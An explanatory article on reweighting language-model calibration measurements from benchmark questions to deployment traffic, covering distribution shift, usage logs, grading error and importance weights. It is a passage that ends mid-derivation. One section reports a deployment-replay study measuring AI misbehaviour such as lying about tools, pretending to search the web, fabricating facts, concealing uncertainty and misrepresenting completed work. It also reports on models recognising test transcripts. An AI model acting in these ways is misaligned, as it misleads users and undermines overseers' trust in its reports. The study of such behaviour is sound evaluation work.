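# Reweighting language model calibration estimates from benchmark questions to deployment questions

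## Why a calibration result belongs to a set of questions

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many can also attach a probability to an answer. A model is calibrated on a set of questions if these probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right.

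Researchers usually measure calibration on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The result may not hold for the questions users ask, which are different and come in different proportions. Statistical methods can adjust a measurement from one set of questions to apply to another, for instance by giving more weight to benchmark questions of the kinds users ask more often. Whether this works depends on how the two sets of questions differ and on what the calibration number averages over.

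### Confidence and correctness

For each question, every calibration measure needs a confidence between 0 and 1 and a verdict on the answer (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect).

Researchers can compute a model's confidence from token probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers have small products, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens. In a related method, P(True), the evaluator shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability of the token for "true". Alternatively, the evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) applies P(True) and stated percentages to every option of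 multiple-choice questions, including the wrong ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Token probabilities are also hard to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to score both kinds of confidence against the correct answers, but found that written reasoning such as "the answer should be C" distorts the probability of the letter C that follows.

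Evaluators also choose how to grade answers. A program can compare option letters, run unit tests on generated code, or check a final number. For freer answers, evaluators use a score threshold or a second model. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) accepts an answer to a reading question if it contains the reference answer or if a word-overlap score reaches 0.60, and accepts most summaries if a different overlap score reaches 0.30. Raising either threshold would mark some accepted answers incorrect without changing any confidence. Evaluators also need a rule for refusals. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. So comparing calibration between two sets of questions means little unless the evaluator uses the same confidence method and grading rule for both.

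### The measures

A distribution of questions P lists every question that might come up and its share of the total. When the model answers a question drawn from P, C is its confidence and Y is the correctness of its answer. E_P is the average over P.

- The reliability curve is the share of correct answers at each level of confidence, $r_P(c) = P(Y=1 \mid C=c)$. For a calibrated model it is the diagonal, $r_P(c)=c$. Where the curve runs below the diagonal, the model is overconfident.
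- The calibration error is the average distance between confidence and that curve, $E_P\,|r_P(C)-C|$.
- The mean gap is average confidence minus average accuracy, $E_P[C]-E_P[Y]$. It is positive when the model is overconfident overall.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, $E_P[(C-Y)^2]$.

The calibration error is always at least as large as the absolute mean gap, which Afrin and Shihab use as a lower bound. It can be much larger, because overconfidence at one confidence level and underconfidence at another cancel in the mean gap.

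The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) write it as the sum of the average of $(r_P(C)-C)^2$ and the average of $r_P(C)(1-r_P(C))$. The second term is large when right and wrong answers share the same confidence, so one model can have a better Brier score than another but worse calibration. Calibration error alone, however, can favor an uninformative model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model has zero calibration error if it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which stated confidence, after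 recalibration, stayed near the overall accuracy of 28% and never rose above 0.50 in nine of ten test conditions. It had a lower calibration error than a probe of the model's internal state but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.152).

With a finite sample, evaluators estimate calibration error by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. This estimate, called the expected calibration error (ECE), depends on the choice of bins. For the 842 questions in the comparison just described, going from 15 bins to 10 lowered the probe's ECE from 0.050 to 0.034 but that of stated confidence only from 0.037 to 0.033, which removed most of the difference between them. Stated confidence is also harder to bin because models favour a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond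 0–100*, found that each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses, which leaves many bins almost empty.

P appears in all of these definitions. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) explicitly writes binned calibration error as a function of the model's parameters and the data distribution. Afrin and Shihab, who study models that grade other models' answers, call calibration "local to a distribution, not an intrinsic property of the judge". P affects calibration error in two ways. It determines how much each level of confidence counts, and it shapes the reliability curve, since each point on the curve is an average over all the questions that the model answers at that confidence.

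### Two groups at one confidence

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and is right on 90% of the questions in group A and 60% of those in group B. A benchmark has two A questions for each B question, so the share of correct answers is (2 × 90% + 60%) / 3 = 80%, and the model looks perfectly calibrated. In deployment the proportions are reversed, so the share is (90% + 2 × 60%) / 3 = 70%, even though the model and its accuracy on each group are unchanged.

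| Questions | Correct at confidence 0.8 | Mean gap | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 90% | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Group B only | 60% | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Benchmark (2 A : 1 B) | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Deployment (1 A : 2 B) | 70% | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The mean gaps and Brier scores of the two mixtures are weighted averages of the group values, but the calibration errors are not. On the benchmark, group errors of 0.10 and 0.20 combine to zero because, at the same stated confidence of 0.8, the model is underconfident on A and overconfident on B. Many combinations of group errors could produce a perfect benchmark result, and each would give a different calibration error under a new mix.

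Detommaso and colleagues note that a calibrated model could be systematically underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations to theorems in functional analysis. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and derived confidence from how well repeated answers agreed. The overall reliability curve lay close to the diagonal. When they split the people by nationality, it stayed acceptable for Americans and French people but was far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. A service with mostly Indian users could not rely on the overall curve. The loss from giving equal confidence to answers with different chances of being right is called grouping loss, and *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux,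 2022) estimates its size in neural networks.

Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident often depends on how difficult the questions are. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. The models were overconfident overall, with an average stated confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, but nearly all of them were underconfident on school science and reading comprehension questions. One of the six sets varies difficulty and little else. The model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. The researchers computed the true probability from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. In a test with two 20-year questions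 for every one-year question, these errors would nearly cancel, leaving a mean gap of about half a percentage point, and a careless reader would conclude that the models were well calibrated.

Benchmark makers often choose hard questions on purpose. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected questions that leading models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then scored 2.7% on the finished set, with a root-mean-square calibration error of 89%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is partly by design. Any model that is usually confident will have a very large calibration error on questions selected because models fail them. The result is useful for understanding calibration on hard questions, but it is a poor forecast of GPT-4o's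 calibration error on the questions its users were asking.

### Source, target and three kinds of shift

The source distribution is the distribution of questions on which someone measured calibration, usually a benchmark. The target distribution is the one they want to make a claim about, usually the questions a deployed model receives. The two can differ in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

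Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes, but the chance of a correct answer to each question stays the same. For example, a tutoring service may receive twice as many geometry questions as the benchmark contains, while the model remains as good at each geometry question as before. The example with groups A and B is also a covariate shift.

Under label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes change, but the inputs that go with each outcome look the same as before. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, give the example of an outbreak in which more patients have the flu but flu causes the same symptoms. In a question-answering version, a model reads a patient's notes and answers yes or no to "Does this patient have the flu?" Suppose 10% of patients have it in ordinary weeks, and both the model's "yes" and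 its "no" answers at confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time. If the rate rises to 20%, the odds that a patient with any given notes has the flu are multiplied by 2.25. The "yes" answers at 0.8 are then right 90% of the time and the "no" answers only 64%. The chance of a correct answer changes for identical notes, which cannot happen under covariate shift.

Conditional shift is a change in the chance of a correct answer to the same question, or to questions that fit the same description. "Who is the prime minister?" can have a different correct answer after an election, and a model trained before the election may keep giving the old answer with the same confidence. A stricter grading rule causes conditional shift because it rejects some answers that the old rule accepted. The shift also occurs when a benchmark's "medicine" category contains textbook questions but users' medical questions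 are vague and leave out symptoms.

The kind of shift depends partly on what the evaluator records. Someone who knows which questions belong to A and which to B sees covariate shift in the earlier example. Someone who has only the confidences sees accuracy at confidence 0.8 fall from 80% to 70%, which is conditional shift in their data. Describing the questions in more detail can therefore turn conditional shift into covariate shift, but some assumption is still necessary. Afrin and Shihab prove that no procedure using graded source answers and ungraded target answers can guarantee calibration on the target without restrictions on how correctness depends on the inputs there. For some pairs of targets that look identical without grades, every procedure has a calibration error of at least 1/4 on one of them.

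### Estimating and correcting

"Adjusting calibration for deployment" can mean either of two tasks. The first is estimating how well calibrated the model's existing confidences would be on the target questions, without changing them. In the two-group example, the estimate is that answers given at 0.8 confidence will be right 70% of the time, a calibration error of 0.10. The second is correcting the confidences, normally with a recalibration map, a function fitted on graded answers that turns raw confidence into corrected confidence. For example, temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the confidence by one fitted number, and Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another.

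In the example, mapping 0.8 to 0.7 eliminates the calibration error in deployment, but it makes the model underconfident on the benchmark and still gives A and B the same confidence. If the system can tell the groups apart when it answers, it can report 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. These values are calibrated under every mix of the two groups. They also lower the Brier score in deployment from 0.22 to 0.19, compared with 0.21 when the system reports 0.7 for both groups.

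Estimating calibration error on the target and correcting the model's confidences use much the same mathematics, which is one reason the two tasks are easy to confuse. The 2023 paper by Popordanoska and colleagues only estimates the error, under label shift and without target labels. Their later paper, *LaSCal* (2024), corrects confidences by finding the temperature that minimizes such an estimate. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) corrects confidences under covariate shift, and *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) does so under label shift.

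A team deciding whether to trust a model needs a calibration estimate, even if it doesn't plan to correct the model's confidences. If it does correct them, it still needs an estimate, because a map fitted under the wrong assumption about the shift can make calibration worse. That estimate should come from answers that weren't used to fit the map, as in Afrin and Shihab's experiments.

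## Using logged deployment traffic as the target

Any adjustment from a benchmark to a deployment needs a description of the target distribution. The most direct source is a service's log of what its users typed. But a log contains greetings, requests for pictures and pasted drafts as well as questions. It also leaves out some users and covers only one product over one period. An evaluator has to decide what counts as one question and which traffic the calibration claim covers, and these choices can change the result for the same model.

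### Messages, conversations or users

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Ten heavy users ask it 30 questions each, and it gets 85% of them right. Ninety light users ask one question each, and it gets 65% of those right. The heavy users ask 300 of the 390 questions, so the overall accuracy is 80% and the model looks calibrated. If each user counts equally, the average accuracy is 67%, and the model is overconfident.

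Averaging over questions is right for predicting how many wrong answers a service will give, while averaging over users is suited to describing what a typical person can rely on. Averaging over conversations usually falls somewhere between the two, because a 40-message conversation counts no more than a two-message one.

Published figures use all of these units. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated set of statistics on ChatGPT, gives shares of messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users mainly use a language other than English. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classifies conversations. Combining these shares into one set of weights would mix different target distributions.

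The unit also affects the margin of error. One person's questions tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 questions from 50 people usually carry less information than 1,000 questions from 1,000 people.

### What the logs leave out

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used ChatGPT logs to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. Their sample covers only the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, and only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' chats, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build on the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also left out conversations with file attachments because their software couldn't process them. They describe their estimates as most representative of this filtered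 traffic.

An evaluator can handle some exclusions by narrowing the claim, for instance to consumer chats without attachments. Users who opt out of data sharing are harder to handle, because they belong to the target but researchers can't see their questions. Without assumptions about these users, the evaluator can only put bounds on the model's accuracy. If 20% of the answers at confidence 0.8 go to them, and 80% of the other answers at that confidence are correct, the overall share correct is between 64% and 84%. The extremes are unlikely, but people who turn off data sharing may well ask about more private matters, and the evaluator can't use the log to measure how the model does on those.

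### Which messages contain a gradable question

Measuring calibration requires judging whether each answer is correct, and much chat traffic doesn't allow that. Ma and colleagues sort requests into asking (the user wants information or advice), doing (the user wants text, code or other output) and expressing (the user shares a feeling or makes conversation). Most of the 37,845 Australian conversations they studied fell under "doing", and translation was the most common of 24 narrower categories. Translations vary in quality, but there is rarely one correct version to compare them with. An evaluator can drop such requests or set a grading rule for them.

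Dropping requests without gradable answers changes the topic weights. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarises a large study of consumer traffic, puts practical guidance at 29% of use and seeking information and writing at 24% each. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of the guidance requests, 80% of the information requests and 10% of the writing requests have gradable answers. Information requests then make up 70% of the gradable questions in these three topics, although they are about a third of the messages in them. Applying the published shares directly would give information requests less than half the weight they need.

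Many messages, such as "And the second one?", also make no sense without the earlier conversation, so an evaluator should keep that conversation with each sampled message. Other messages look like factual questions but have no obtainable answer, and an evaluator can't identify them from a topic label.

### Topic shares that outsiders can use

Researchers without access to logs can start from published shares. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides downloadable shares under a licence that permits reuse. The data run from July 2024 to September 2026 and cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. They exclude enterprise and Codex use, and OpenAI warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical uses. The study behind the United Nations University's figures excludes business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone who wasn't logged in.

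Usage studies have classes such as "tutoring or teaching" and "specific info", which fit benchmarks poorly because benchmarks tend to be divided into subjects such as chemistry or law. Before using the shares, an evaluator has to sort the benchmark questions into the usage classes, and some classes may end up empty. The shares also don't measure difficulty, so they can correct the broad mix of topics but not a difference between textbook questions and users' questions within a topic.

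Global shares may be wrong for a local service. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests to make, find or analyse images and other media account for 7.8% of messages worldwide, but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Ma and colleagues found that the Australian conversations were more work-related than global ChatGPT use. However, those conversations come from WildChat, a public dataset of chats that users agreed to share in return for free access, while the global figures come from OpenAI's logs. The difference could be due to how Australians use ChatGPT, to the kind of person who uses WildChat, or to both.

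### Weights or a graded sample

One way to use logs in a calibration estimate is to measure how common each kind of question is among unlabelled queries, then use those frequencies to weight benchmark questions whose answers are already graded. This requires no new grading, but it relies on the model being as accurate on a user's question as on a benchmark question of the same kind.

Alternatively, the evaluator can draw a random sample of logged questions, have the model answer them, record its confidence and grade the answers. This measures calibration on the logged traffic directly and needs no benchmark. Most of the work is in grading, since users' questions don't come with answer keys. With 1,000 independently sampled answers and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points, which is small enough to estimate the mean gap usefully. If the sample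 is split into ten equal bins, each bin has only 100 answers, and the standard error in a bin with 80% accuracy is 4 points. A sample of this size is therefore better for checking a weighted estimate than for drawing a detailed reliability curve. If the direct and weighted estimates differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the weights, the grading or the assumption that accuracy carries over.

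OpenAI has published error rates on real prompts. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card (the safety report that accompanied the model in August 2025), gives these figures:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
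| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost level in the claims column, but o3 is slightly worse in the responses column, so the choice of unit affects the comparison. The chart doesn't include the models' confidence, so it can't show whether they were calibrated.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI says these cases are especially error-prone and "not a representative slice of all production traffic". Selecting for errors distorts a calibration estimate, as it did for *Humanity's Last Exam*. OpenAI again reports errors without confidences.

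### Errors in the grading

With thousands of answers to check, evaluators usually let a second model do the grading. Let $a$ be the true accuracy at some confidence level, $s$ the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured accuracy is

$$m = s\,a + f\,(1-a).$$

Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the model is perfectly calibrated. At confidence 0.9 the measured accuracy is 87.5%, and at confidence 0.5 it is 57.5%. The grader's errors make the model appear overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.5.

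If people check a subsample, the evaluator can estimate $s$ and $f$ and solve for the true accuracy, $a=(m-f)/(s-f)$. The subsample has to include answers the grader rejected as well as those it accepted, because otherwise the evaluator can't estimate how many correct answers the grader rejects. It should also cover every confidence level, because the grader may be more likely to accept a wrong answer that is stated confidently. The correction is itself uncertain, because $s$ and $f$ are estimates. If people check 100 wrong answers and the grader accepted 20 of them, the standard error of $f$ is 4 percentage points.

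Errors by the classifier that sorts questions into topics also affect the weights. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, compares its classifiers with human labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for the purpose of a conversation, on 194 hand-labelled examples, but only 0.55 for whether it was asking, doing or expressing. Precision for "expressing" was 0.35, so about two thirds of the conversations with that label belonged elsewhere. If a classifier with that precision put 10% of traffic in the class, 6.5% of all traffic would be there by mistake. Kappa alone doesn't show which class is too large. Ma and colleagues report a kappa of 0.715 on 100 conversations for their labels of Australian subject areas, but this doesn't show whether any particular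 area is too large.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Before a release, a developer has plenty of traffic from the old model but none from the new one. Williams and colleagues deal with this by replaying old conversations. They pick a user's message at random from recent traffic, keep the conversation only up to and including that message (the prefix), and have the candidate model write the next reply. A grader model checks the reply for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with a given behaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur once the new model is deployed. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

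They write $X \to Y$ for replies by model X to conversation prefixes from the deployment of model Y. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is the rate in 5.4 → 5.2, where GPT-5.4 continues conversations that users had with GPT-5.2. They generate one reply per conversation because simulating several turns hadn't noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts afterwards, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

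They measure error as a ratio, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 is off by a factor of two if the real rate is 5 or 20. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5× across the forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | Forecast from replay | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Actual rate under GPT-5.4 | Forecast error |
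|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Conceals uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | 21× |

("Calculator hacking" means using the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web.)

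Replay forecast the jump in lying about tools almost exactly. For fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, assuming no change was more accurate. Replay scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better on categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5×, with the smaller error in eight of 11.

Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests, which cover nine of the categories and use prompts that had previously made models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 changes of at least 1.5× in ordinary use. Replay, which uses a representative sample of ordinary conversations, correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them, while the usual tests correctly predicted 7.

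### Changed conversations or an unfaithful replay

A forecast can fail because users of the new model write different prefixes, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real service. Williams and colleagues separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after the release. Writing $r$ for the rate of a behaviour, the ratio of the real rate to the forecast splits into two factors:

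$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}.$$

In the first factor on the right, the model and the prefixes are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the replay environment. In the second, only the source of the prefixes differs. The factors can partly cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the old prefixes multiply it by 1.5, the forecast is only 25% too low.

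Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation and the live service used different software to generate replies, and they have since changed the simulation's software. Tools are a more basic problem, because a web search or a file may return something different on replay. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports a median environment error of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour such as lying about tools. It couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had changed too much. OpenAI has kept using the method, most recently with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

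Traffic also changes while a model is in service. When Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates, the rate for a typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though the largest changes occurred between models. Part of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as new system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). The researchers sampled prefixes from long periods to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent traffic might have been the better choice.

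### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside evaluators can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could stand in for them. The version they used contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, and compared the rates of undesired behaviour with those in real traffic.

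Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private traffic. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is fairly good given the age of the conversations, but an evaluator who needs the actual rate of a behaviour would often be wrong by a factor of two or three.

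Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat gave much worse predictions for six categories that they associate with agentic use, in which a model works through a task with tools: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, lying about tools, calculator hacking, fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty. WildChat contains little of this kind of work. Most of its conversations are short, and about 3% of those sampled are only a greeting. This is discouraging for calibration, since fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty are the categories closest to it.

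Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to judge misaligned behaviour. Without it, the average error for these categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that estimates for concealed uncertainty worsened most. A grader that sees only a confident answer has little evidence of whether the model had doubts.

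### From rates of misbehaviour to calibration

These studies forecast how often models do something undesirable, not how well calibrated they are, and their error figures don't transfer to calibration. An estimate within a factor of 1.5 is good for a behaviour that occurs in 20 of 100,000 replies. But if a model is wrong 20% of the time, an estimate that close could be anywhere from 13% to 30%, which puts accuracy between 70% and 87%. At a confidence of 0.8, that range includes both clear overconfidence and clear underconfidence. A calibration estimate also needs the accuracy at each level of confidence, not only the overall rate.

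Grader error also matters more for calibration. Williams and colleagues use the same grader for the forecast and the outcome, so a grader that is too strict can shift both by the same amount and leave the comparison intact. Calibration compares the grader's verdicts with the model's confidence, so a grader that is too strict makes the model look overconfident. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision than its other graders.

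The sampling method does carry over to calibration. An evaluator could replay recent prefixes with a candidate model, record its confidence in each gradable answer, and have people check some of the grades. The evaluator could also split the error in the same way, using accuracy at a given confidence instead of the rate of misbehaviour. The environment would probably still matter, because a model that can search the web may answer a question correctly in the live service but incorrectly in a replay where the search fails.

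Replay might also avoid a problem that reweighting can't fix. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, including those from a mathematics competition, but only 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed conversations. The study didn't examine whether models state their confidence differently when they recognise a test, but if they do, almost every benchmark question would be affected and reweighting wouldn't help.

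### How a new model changes what people ask

Even a perfect replay uses questions that people asked the old model, and the mix of topics can change quickly. In the study that the United Nations University summarises, seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of use within about a year, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. An evaluator using the older shares would give information requests 0.39 times the weight of writing requests, even though the two were equally common by the end of the period.

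Some changes in traffic follow directly from new abilities. OpenAI reports that the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% after it released a new image generator in April 2026. Weights estimated from a March log would have been too low for these requests, and the log would have contained few examples of uses that only the new tool made possible.

People also change how they use a model when there is no new release. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) similarly began with a narrow set of uses and gradually turned to more sensitive subjects such as health and mental health. If a service has many new users, its mix of questions will therefore probably shift as they gain experience, and may include more questions on subjects where a confident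 wrong answer does more harm.

Difficulty is harder to track than topic. If a new model can solve problems the old one couldn't, people may start giving it harder problems in the same subjects. The topic shares and any weights based on them would stay the same, but calibration could change considerably.

Across the GPT-5 releases, changes in the prefixes caused only moderate forecast errors, but these models were released within months of each other and could do much the same things. Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that errors would stay moderate after a large change in what a model can do. After such a change, a forecast from old traffic is best treated as provisional until the new model has its own traffic. For GPT-5.4, they began measuring seven days after the release and stopped after 21, and an evaluator could grade a sample of the new model's traffic for calibration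 on the same schedule.

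## Weighting benchmark questions by their frequency in the target

Once an evaluator has a sample of the target's questions, importance weighting can turn graded benchmark answers into an estimate for the deployment. The importance weight of a question $x$ is

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the question's share of the source distribution $P$ and $q(x)$ is its share of the target distribution $Q$. A question with a weight of 2 is twice as common in the target, so its answer counts double.

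### From a target average to a source average

Suppose the evaluator wants the target average of some quantity $h$, such as the squared difference between confidence and correctness. If $h(x)$ is its average value on question $x$, then

$$E_Q[h]=\sum_x q(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,h(x)=E_P[w\,h].$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $p(x)$, so it requires overlap, meaning that every question with a positive share of the target must have a positive share of the source. The identity also uses the same $h(x)$ for both distributions, which is the covariate shift assumption. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, derive the identity for the losses that recalibration methods minimize. Afrin and Shihab prove it for any loss that depends on confidence and correctness, provided the confidence is a fixed function of the complete input, including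 any random seed.

Setting $h=C-Y$ gives the mean gap, and $h=(C-Y)^2$ gives the Brier score. In the earlier example, group A makes up two thirds of the benchmark and one third of the deployment, so group A has weight 0.5 and group B has weight 2. The weighted mean gap is ⅔ × 0.5 × (−0.10) + ⅓ × 2 × 0.20 = 0.10. The weighted Brier score is ⅔ × 0.5 × 0.10 + ⅓ × 2 × 0.28 = 0.22. Both match the values for the deployment mix, although the calculation uses only benchmark answers.

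### The reliability curve

To estimate calibration error, the evaluator first has to reweight the reliability curve, because a single answer is only right or wrong, and its distance from the curve depends on the other answers at the same confidence. In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) instead put ECE directly into the identity, as if each question had a calibration error of its own.

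The target curve at confidence $c$ is the share of target answers that are correct and have confidence $c$, divided by the share that have confidence $c$. Applying the identity to both shares gives

$$r_Q(c)=\frac{E_P[wY\mid C=c]}{E_P[w\mid C=c]}.$$

For the two groups, the numerator at 0.8 is ⅔ × 0.5 × 0.9 + ⅓ × 2 × 0.6 = 0.7 and the denominator is 1, so the estimated accuracy is 70%. The calibration error on the target is the weighted average distance between this new curve and the model's confidence, $E_P[w\,|r_Q(C)-C|]$.

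With a finite sample, the evaluator estimates the accuracy in each bin by dividing the total weight of the correct answers by the total weight of all the answers in the bin. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) use this estimate for covariate shift in *Distribution-free binary classification*. To get a weighted ECE, the evaluator also averages the confidences in each bin with the same weights and counts each bin in proportion to its total weight. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) gives the same calculation, but with weights that depend on the outcome, which makes it a correction for label shift. The weights are needed within bins as well as across them. In the two-group example, all the answers fall into one bin, so an evaluator who reweighted only the bins would still find no error.

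Subtracting the source curve from the target curve shows what moves it:

$$r_Q(c)-r_P(c)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_P(w,Y\mid C=c)}{E_P[w\mid C=c]}.$$

The curve falls at confidence $c$ if, among answers with that confidence, the model is right less often on questions that are more common in the target.

If the weights depend only on confidence, they are constant at each confidence level, so the covariance is zero and the calibration curve does not change. Only the weight of each level changes. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time at confidence 0.6 and 80% of the time at 0.9. If the benchmark answers are split evenly between the two levels, the calibration error is 0.05. If 80% of the target answers are at 0.9, the error is 0.08. A model that was perfectly calibrated on the benchmark would remain so after reweighting. But weighting by confidence alone assumes that a confidence of 0.9 is as reliable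 in deployment as on the benchmark, an assumption the evaluator usually wants to test.

### Estimating weights with a classifier

For a few broad topics, the evaluator can count questions and divide each topic's share of the target by its share of the benchmark. This doesn't work for individual questions, because almost every question occurs only once. The usual solution is to mix the benchmark questions with ungraded questions from the target and train a classifier to predict which set each one came from.

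Let $d(x)$ be the classifier's probability that question $x$ came from the target, and let $n_P$ and $n_Q$ be the numbers of source and target questions in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds $d(x)/(1-d(x))$ equal $n_Q\,q(x)$ divided by $n_P\,p(x)$. Rearranging gives

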